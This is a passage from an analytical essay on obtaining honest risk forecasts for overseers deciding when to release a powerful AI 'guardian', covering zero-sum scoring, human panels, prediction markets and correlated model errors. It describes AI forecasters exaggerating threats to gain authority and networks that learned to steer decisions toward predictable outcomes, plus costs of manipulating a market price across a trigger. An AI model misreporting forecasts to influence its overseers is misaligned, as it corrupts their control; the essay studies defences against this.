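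They would need to know that figure accurately. If they know each benefit only to within a range 0.01 wide and always deduct the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by misreporting. Yet in the earlier trigger example, a stake of 0.01 was enough to make the guardian report a 5% risk as 15%. Boutilier points out that the temptation to misreport is greatest near the point where the decision changes, and a decision maker who is almost indifferent there loses little by choosing wrongly. This limits the harm only if the overseers have put the trigger in the right place.

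Getting forecasters to participate willingly can also be expensive. A forecaster that would profit greatly from the guardian's release might stay silent rather than accept the deduction, so the overseers might have to pay it as much as it stood to lose. Boutilier suggests choosing experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or who have no choice about taking part.

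Compensation doesn't solve the problem of the unscored forecast. The mayor will see whether it rains no matter where the ceremony is held, but the guardian's overseers see only the result of the action that is taken. They could deduct the advantage a forecaster gets from the more predictable action, but they would first have to know how predictable each action's results are, which is what they are asking the forecaster.

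### Zero-sum scoring

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each for doing better than the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i's score after action a is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [sum of s(pⱼ, q) over all rivals j] / (n − 1)

where pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the chosen action, q is the true probability and s(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p under a symmetric, strictly proper rule. Each forecaster gets its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, so the scores add up to zero. If the guardian's intervention makes the world easier to predict, every forecaster's raw score rises by the same amount and the differences don't change.

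The overseers also need a rule for acting on conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version they are optimistic, judging each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. With a trigger for holding back, this means that the guardian intervenes only if the lowest forecast is above 25%. When the true risk is 20% and both forecasters give the correct 1% for intervention, the expected log scores are:

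| A's forecast for holding back | B's forecast for holding back | Guardian | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | holds back | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | holds back | −0.026 | +0.026 |
| 30% | 30% | intervenes | 0 | 0 |

Joint exaggeration is unstable because either forecaster can gain 0.026 by switching to a truthful forecast. The switch makes the guardian hold back, so the overseers score the other forecaster's false forecast.

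The general proof uses the same logic. A forecaster who reports the truth about every action can't expect less than zero, because no rival can have a better expected score than an honest forecast. Since the scores add up to zero, nobody can expect more than zero in equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report. If a false forecast makes a bad action look better than the best one, then under the optimistic rule some rival can report the truth about the chosen action without changing the choice, and so expect a positive score. If a forecaster instead makes the best action look worse than it is, a rival who reports the truth about it gets the overseers to choose it, and also expects a positive score. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the overseers take the best action and the forecasts for it are honest.

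The preprint, Hudson (2024), includes a uniqueness theorem stating that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result must be zero-sum. The published theorem covers only symmetric rules that work whatever the decision maker's preferences are, and it allows an extra payment that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. If two forecasters were each paid for their own accuracy, both would have a reason to exaggerate.

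### Acting on conflicting forecasts

The optimistic rule suits a guardian poorly because forecasters make honest mistakes. If one forecaster mistakes a 40% risk for a 10% risk, the guardian does not act. Averaging the forecasts seems more sensible, and Hudson proves that it works for two forecasters if the decision maker compares the average forecasts for each action and has preferences consistent with expected-utility theory.

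But averaging can fail when the trigger depends only on the forecasts for holding back. Suppose the trigger's threshold is below 45%, A reports a 90% risk, and B honestly reports 20%. The average is 55%, and it would still be 45% if B reported zero, so the guardian intervenes whatever B reports. The overseers then never score A's forecast, and A isn't penalized for its error. To prevent this, B needs a way to make them test A's forecast. In Hudson's version, B can exaggerate the risk of intervening until holding back looks better, then gain a better score from A's error. With three or more forecasters, Hudson's guarantee for averages no longer holds, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

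Another of Hudson's rules, picking one forecaster at random and acting on its forecasts alone, suits a trigger better. If A reports 90% and the overseers pick B, the guardian holds back and A scores badly for exaggerating. If one forecaster honestly underestimated the threat, the guardian would stay idle only if the overseers had picked that forecaster. However, the overseers would have to ignore the other forecasts, which might be hard in an emergency.

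Overseers may also want honest forecasts for the actions they reject, for instance to judge how much danger would return if they ended an intervention. Zero-sum scoring gives a forecaster no reason to lie about these actions, but it gives only a weak reason to be accurate. A very large lie is risky because a rival might gain by getting the overseers to take the action, which would expose the lie. For stricter honesty, overseers can choose among actions at random. Hudson improves on Chen and colleagues here because the overseers need to randomise only among actions they would find acceptable if they knew the truth. For example, they could choose at random between inspecting a laboratory and quarantining it, with an air strike excluded from the options.

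The actions have to be specific. If "intervene" could mean anything from an inspection to an air strike, a forecast might influence which one the guardian chose, and the forecaster could again steer events towards whatever was easiest to predict. Hudson shows that overseers can search a long list of detailed actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 interventions would take about ten comparisons.

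### When one forecaster knows more

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the incentive to exaggerate can return in full. Suppose A knows that the risk is 20% if the guardian holds back and 1% if it intervenes, while B knows nothing and reports 50% for both. A expects to beat B by 0.19 if the guardian holds back and by 0.64 if it intervenes. By reporting 30% for holding back, A gets the guardian to intervene and gains 0.44, the same as it would have gained with no rival.

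A forecaster scored against its rivals profits most when the action taken is the one it knows more about than they do, even if that action is a bad one. Chen and colleagues describe this motive in a decision market where a manager is choosing between two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%. An expert who knows that the first developer's chance is really 70% can profit from that knowledge only if the manager hires the first developer, so the expert pretends that the second is incompetent. Similarly, a forecaster with unusually good information about a guardian's methods would have a reason to want the guardian to intervene.

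Using two copies of one model would nearly satisfy the assumption, but the copies would share mistakes as well as knowledge. If both overestimated a threat, neither would know enough to gain by correcting the error. Overseers would like rivals that have the same knowledge but make different mistakes, and these two goals conflict.

Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove a forecaster's stake in the guardian's authority either. In the table above, a forecaster gains only 0.026 by exposing a rival's exaggeration. If each forecaster valued the guardian's release at more than that, both could keep reporting 30% without having agreed to inflate the threat. The overseers could scale up the scores or deduct the benefit of release as Boutilier suggests. They should also make sure that forecasters can only forecast, because one with other powers could win by changing events to make its rival's forecast wrong.

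### Toy experiments and language models

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. In each simulated problem, a decision maker chose among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight other variables described the situation, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The training rewarded the forecasting networks for influencing the decision, so that any weakness in the scoring would show.

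With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early improvement. They had learned to steer the decision towards predictable results, and the decision maker's gains levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. This held whether a network competed against an identical copy or against a version of itself with some connections randomly switched off, which made their forecasts differ slightly.

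A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between the slightly different versions reduced manipulation faster and more thoroughly than just removing the reward for it. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as removing the reward.

These results support the theory, but the test was easier than a guardian's situation would be. The decision maker chose actions at random, favouring the better ones, so even an action it was unlikely to choose had some chance of being taken and exposing a false forecast. With a fixed trigger, a guardian would never take the actions the trigger rules out, so false forecasts about them would not be exposed. The slightly different networks also had nearly the same information, so their success is weak evidence about rivals with very different information. Hudson suggests studying more realistic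 environments and forecasters with different information next.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of zero-sum scoring on language models. Hudson's guarantee holds only in equilibrium, and the nearest evidence gives some reason to doubt that language models would reach it. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic economic experiments with language models instead of people. The models traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, and their markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human ones or never reached it. The transcripts also suggest that the models often closed deals out of urgency rather than strategy. Forecasters that behaved this way might leave a rival's exaggeration unchallenged even when exposing it would improve their own scores.

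Overseers also can't rely on describing the scoring rule in a prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives built into the structure of bargaining and committee tasks changed how frontier models behaved, but that stating an incentive was not enough to make a model act on it. The researchers correctly predicted that a stated incentive would have no effect in a task where models sorted an inbox. A fair test of zero-sum scoring would therefore have to train language models on the scores, preferably with rivals that had seen different evidence.

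## Human panels and prediction markets

Training rules, erasures and competitive scoring are all meant to make an AI forecaster indifferent to the guardian's authority. Overseers could instead ask a panel of people who gain nothing from that authority, or open a prediction market. People also used to be clearly more accurate than AI forecasters, but by late 2026 they had mostly lost that advantage on ordinary questions, and there is little evidence that they ever had it on catastrophes.

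### People against AI forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with share prices, economic statistics and similar records. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about one-off events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

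"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure was around 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results may mean there is no real difference, or that the superforecasters answered too few questions to reveal one. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters.

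Their answers also date from July 2024. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since then, which it says grows less reliable over time, and in July it planned a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, since a guardian's overseers would want a panel at its best.

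The more awkward criticism is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with those prices and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

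Seeing the market price improves a model's forecasts a lot. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The leading systems do far more research than these baselines, so they might lose less without the price. But a guardian's forecaster will often face a threat that has no market, and the parity finding is weak evidence of how well it would forecast one.

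Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer a random sample of the bots' own questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The score for the bots on an event that happened is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is like the professionals giving the actual outcome a 50% probability and the bots giving it 49.9%, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points, which is like giving the outcome 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. In summer 2026, individual professionals still took the top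 four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about what a forecaster would score by giving the actual outcome a 44% chance when its opponent gave it 50%. A large crowd can therefore be much worse than a small one, and overseers should choose members by their records. Metaculus picked its spring team of bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, so that lucky guesses on the questions both groups answered would not inflate the team's score. Overseers could choose a panel or an ensemble the same way, but only using questions that resolve within months.

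AI forecasters have also done well in other contests. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he had changed his mind by August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that AI agents then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and AI agents. He works with a company that makes one of those agents.

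AI forecasters are also much faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, where a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A guardian's overseers may need a forecast sooner than that. The argument for a human panel therefore has to be that people make different mistakes from AI systems and were not trained alongside the guardian, and can no longer be that they forecast better.

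### What a panel wants

Human forecasters can also have a stake in their forecasts. A virologist whose laboratory would receive emergency funds after a warning has a positive b in the earlier toy model, and so does an official whose department would direct the guardian. Overseers can screen for such interests by checking employers and bank accounts, which is easier than inspecting a neural network, but they can't screen out a forecaster's wish to look good.

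*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) explains how forecasts are distorted when rewards, whether prizes or reputation, go only to the top few forecasters. In a hypothetical panel, ten members all believe a risk is 20%, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 20% and the tie is broken at random, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one member reports 19% instead, that member wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which they all believe is 80% likely. For unlikely threats, a contest like this rewards people for reporting a lower probability than the consensus.

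The paper's remedies include paying the whole panel according to the accuracy of its joint forecast, which also gives members a reason to share what they know, and keeping the winners anonymous. If overseers did both, the panel would have little to gain except its fee, so the fee would have to be attractive.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on human panels that forecast catastrophes comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose near-term results were discussed earlier in connection with erasures. Superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and biological threats, and answered many shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute took them through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

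| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. The second explanation is supported by the fact that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years.

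A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, though both groups had thought hard about the question.

With such a gap, the choice of panel may determine whether a guardian can act. If it were allowed to act once the estimated risk of extinction by 2100 reached 3%, the median expert's estimate would permit action and the median superforecaster's would not. The experts were also not a neutral sample of their fields. Comments under the announcement point out that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters.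 The experts may still be right, since people may join such a movement because they have looked at the evidence. But these differences show that overseers should settle the rules for choosing a panel before there is a threat to assess, and that the guardian should have no say in them.

Estimates also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when respondents gave odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An institute employee suggested in the comments that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, but nobody had tested how much less.

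### Why the track record doesn't settle it

The two groups were nearly equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions, so their record can't show which of them to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Among individuals, short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

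Even if one group had clearly won, the result would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting current conditions or trends to continue, but a guardian's overseers need someone who can tell when they are about to change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't outperform the trend rule.

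Waiting won't settle the disagreement about extinction either. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and a decade without it would barely favor the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 6% is about 0.08% a year and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.013%. The probability of ten years without extinction is then 99.2% on the experts' view and 99.9% on the superforecasters'. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups should be about 50.2% confident in the superforecasters after such a decade.

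Overseers can therefore only judge the arguments, or use both groups' forecasts and accept a wide range. They could score forecasts of precursor events, such as a theft from a high-security laboratory, but the two groups agreed on most short-range questions in the tournament. The groups seem to disagree mainly about what follows from such events, and no one can score those forecasts.

### Disinterested and too low

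The superforecasters and the experts both made large errors in the same direction on some of the short-range questions. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

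Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent tests because they concern the same technology. But the pattern has continued. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one before the year ended.

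As far as anyone knows, these forecasters had nothing to gain from a low figure. Their error belongs to e in the toy model, and here e was negative. The same error would make threat estimates too low. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI with some new capability, and would follow half the time if that AI existed. A panel that gives the capability a 2.3% chance would put the catastrophe at about 1.2%. If the right figure for the capability were 40%, the right figure for the catastrophe would be 20%.

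Adding a fixed correction to every panel's estimate would not be safe, because the same participants did not underestimate change in every field. They were too optimistic about climate technology, and expected direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to reach at least thirty times its actual 2024 level. Overseers could correct forecasts about AI upwards based on the record so far, but anyone who wanted the guardian released would suggest the same thing, so overseers should fix the size of the correction in advance.

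### Pricing the end of the world

A prediction market can work without disinterested people. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the contract's price serves as the probability estimate. If alarmists push the price to 15 cents when the risk is 5%, anyone who knows the true risk can sell and expect to make 10 cents per contract.

A prediction market's price can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worthless to every buyer, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. Sellers must leave a deposit with the exchange to cover a possible payout, so someone who sells the contract at 6 cents has to leave another 94 cents there until 2100. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, even a seller who was certain of humanity's survival would refuse any price below about 95 cents. An exchange could attract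 sellers by paying interest on deposits, but the price would then drop to almost nothing, whatever the risk, so overseers would be looking at a price set by the exchange's terms.

Smaller disasters distort market prices in the same way, but less. If traders think there is an even chance that the exchange would still pay out after a nuclear war, a contract that pays $1 in the event of war is worth only 3 cents when the risk is 6%. Prices can also be too high, because people may pay extra for money that arrives in a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. Both distortions should be small for an event that kills 10,000 people within six months, and smaller still for a laboratory theft. Markets are best suited to modest threats and early indicators, on which forecasters of any kind can build a record.

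### Traders who could cause the event

Every calculation so far has assumed that traders can't affect the events they bet on. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) starts from the fact that some can. A market on a terrorist attack may reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch may reward an employee for sabotaging it. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a pathogen release costs 2 cents, a group that plans a release can multiply its money by fifty. Liquidity makes prices informative, but it also increases the reward for harm, because the group can buy more contracts before the price rises.

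Traders can also interfere with the evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions people who, to avoid losing a bet, threatened journalists into suppressing information. This is apparently rare, but a market that could release a guardian would give traders much stronger motives to interfere.

Shi and colleagues look for payment rules that never reward anyone for making the bad event more likely. A simple rule of this kind, constructed here for illustration, pays each forecaster the usual Brier score as a penalty and adds a bonus of 1 if no catastrophe happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best. For an honest forecaster who puts the risk at p, the expected payment becomes

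−p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = (1 − p)²

which falls as the catastrophe becomes more likely. Without the bonus, a forecaster who could cause the catastrophe and predict it with certainty would get the best possible score.

Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any such rule will in the worst case cost the organiser roughly n times as much as one that does not address the problem. In the illustration, the total cost grows with the number of forecasters because each one needs a separate bonus.

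Besides being costly, a bonus paid when no catastrophe happens gives forecasters a stake in the guardian's authority, because they also collect it when the guardian prevents a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where releasing the guardian cuts the risk from 8% to 3%, the bonus raises a forecaster's gain from exaggerating from about 0.04 to about 0.09. Overseers would therefore have to combine the bonus with something like erasures, scoring only forecasts that couldn't have released the guardian. A cruder protection is to cap how much anyone can win, which keeps the reward for an attack small but also limits how much informed traders can do to correct a false price.

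### Moving a price across a trigger

Catastrophe markets would probably be thin. Alexander notes that platforms have been slow to offer conditional questions partly because sports betting draws more customers. Organisers can make up for missing traders with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and moves the price after each trade. In the standard design, a buyer who raises the price from p₀ to p₁ pays

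L × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

where L measures how much money the organiser has put behind the market.

With L at $1,000, pushing a price from 5% to a trigger of 10% costs $54. If the true risk is 5%, the buyer gets back about $37 on average, so the expected loss is $17. A company hoping to sell equipment to the guardian or a frightened citizen could easily afford that. With L at $1 million, the expected loss rises to about $17,000, which is still very little for control over a powerful AI.

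Defenders of markets reply that other traders will tend to correct a manipulated price because they can profit from doing so. This is a good argument when people consult the price over months, but it is weaker when even a brief rise above 10% has consequences, because traders must then correct the price before the guardian acts.

Cancelled bets make the manipulation problem worse. The overseers want to know the unmitigated risk, so the natural contract applies only if the guardian holds back, and the exchange refunds all bets if it acts, as in the decision markets described earlier. A manipulator who succeeds in releasing the guardian therefore gets the $54 back, and loses money only if the attempt fails. The traders who bet against the false price also get refunds, so they earn nothing for having been right.

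### When nobody will see the outcome

Overseers may never observe the outcome that would settle a bet on extinction, the unmitigated risk, or the long-run effects of a policy. Some researchers have therefore tried scoring forecasters against each other's opinions.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and others proposed in 2021, randomly divides forecasters into two groups and rewards each group for predicting the other's forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and report honestly should therefore give their own best guess about the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes two tests. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts in ten tasks. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. They were slightly less accurate than those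 scored on real outcomes, but the difference was not significant, and they took as much time and consulted as many sources. In the second test, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent.

These results are promising, although according to the review, the first test was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to having two groups judge one another. Reciprocal scoring also rewards agreement, while a warning often starts with someone who knows something others don't. Suppose the public evidence puts a risk at 5%, but one group has seen a leaked document that raises it to 30%. If its members think there is an even chance that the other group has seen the document too, their best report is 17.5%, halfway between the two figures. But they should expect an informed rival to lower its forecast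 in the same way, which makes 11% a better report, and then 8%. Repeating this reasoning brings the report down to 5%, so the document has no effect on the forecast.

The tournament on existential risk also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk, and the institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of accuracy. It may be, but people near the middle of a crowd may also find the crowd easier to predict.

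Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that deals with part of this problem. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on how far they moved the forecast towards the final one, r. For someone who changes it from q₀ to q, the payment is

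r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who raises a forecast from 5% to 15% earns about 0.13 if the final forecast is 20%, and loses about 0.05 if it is back at 5%.

The final forecaster is a reasonable judge because they have seen everyone's forecasts and have evidence of their own. An earlier forecaster might still try to mislead the judge, but the lie has little effect if enough independent evidence arrives in between. The number of later forecasters needed grows only slowly as the organiser reduces the incentive to lie. Traders also no longer profit from hiding the leaked document, since a trader who reveals its implications can expect later traders to build on them. If everyone repeats the first forecast, nobody earns anything from the scored payments because nobody has improved on it.

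The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth. The last assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose ten traders have each read one of the copied articles in the earlier pandemic example. If they took each other's forecasts as new evidence, they would push the market's forecast to about 75%, when the articles justified only about 7%. In an ordinary market, they would eventually lose money if the event tended not to happen, but a self-resolving market treats 75% as the truth and pays almost everyone who helped push the forecast there.

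Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, but not the only one. Srinivasan and colleagues consider the other equilibria less plausible, and call experiments the most important next step. They also suggest putting trusted forecasters at the end of the market, which would suit a guardian's overseers. But the overseers would then be choosing a panel again, because those few forecasters would decide what counted as true.

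### Markets full of AI traders

A market seems to add many people with their own knowledge and money at risk, which an ensemble of AI forecasters lacks. It is less clear how many traders are still people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a company founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The easy profits then ran out, partly because rivals with similar AIs had started competing for them.

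Many of these systems may rest on the same few models. After the spring FutureEval round, Metaculus surveyed the people who built bots other than its own. All ten of the highest-scoring respondents used recent versions of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If the traders who set a market price resemble these bots, an overseer who compares that price with a GPT-based forecast is partly comparing the model with itself.

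AI forecasters also rely on market prices, so the influence runs both ways. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its explanation of its forecast for one meeting, the system said it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. A rumour that raises the price can therefore raise the AI forecasts, which are then used to justify the price. If three sources all report 15%, two of them may only be repeating the third.

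Competition for profit may keep AI traders more varied than AI forecasters who share a benchmark. A trader who only repeats the market price makes no profit, so AI traders have to find evidence that others missed, while a forecaster on a leaderboard can do quite well by staying close to the consensus. Nobody seems to have measured this for catastrophes, where there is little profit to compete for.

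Agreement between human and AI forecasters is hard to interpret before a question resolves. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared forecasts of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One AI system gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may have judged the evidence well or relied on the same pessimistic experts.

Overseers who want a human panel as a separate source will have to keep market prices and AI forecasts from influencing it. They could collect the panel's estimates before its members see either, and ask members to record which tools they used, because someone who researches a threat with a chatbot may repeat the chatbot's errors. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but a guardian's overseers would need to hide forecasts in both directions.

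## Measuring how independent the forecasters are

Overseers who don't want to rely on a single forecaster will probably average the forecasts of an ensemble of AI systems, people or both. Averaging protects only against mistakes that the members don't share, so overseers need to know the error correlation, which is the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

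### What averaging removes

Suppose one forecaster puts a risk at 5%, another puts it at 25%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0625, which average 0.0325. The average forecast is 15%, and its squared error is only 0.0225. The saving of 0.01 is the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 15%. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, state the general rule, which dates from 1994:

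squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

The rule holds whatever the outcome. If both forecasters had said 25%, averaging would have saved nothing.

A similar formula covers many questions at once. If each of N forecasters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

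The effective number of forecasters is how many fully independent forecasters the group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Ten are equivalent to 1.26. As more are added, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds 1.3. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, averaging three independent forecasts would reduce the typical error to 5.8 points. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three would reduce it to 9.2 points, and averaging a thousand only to 8.8.

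These formulas leave out any constant bias. If every forecaster overstates threats by five points on average, so does the ensemble, however large it is.

### How similar the models' errors are

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation hardly changed. Spiro says the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but by the formula above, 1.3 is the upper limit however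 many such models are used.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice exam questions and 71 on another. It measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree on the right answer anyway. In the larger group, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

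Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They used a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if the models were independent. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. Similarity rose with capability even among models from different developers, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. A guardian's overseers would naturally pick the most capable models, which seem to be the least independent.

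Forecasts are numbers rather than choices from a list, so *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) may be a closer comparison. Fifteen fairly small open models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. Letting copies of a model debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error unchanged, so overseers shouldn't treat agreement after a discussion as a sign of accuracy.

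Similar results come from AI judges, which are models that assess text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same method on 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops.

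| Study | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Yes-or-no forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 from 3 models |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Fermi questions, different models | 0.59 | 1.7 from 30 answers |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 from 9 judges |
| *SynthAVE* | Product data | 0.36 | 2.6 from 21 judges |

### The luck of the outcome

Spiro's figure is the only one in the table for actual forecasts, and it is probably too high. Each measured error combines the forecaster's own mistake with the luck of the outcome, which is the same for everyone. Suppose a risk really is 20%, and one forecaster says 15% while another says 25%. Their mistakes are in opposite directions, but their measured errors are −85 and −75 points if the event happens, and +15 and +25 if it doesn't. Either way, their mistakes seem similar.

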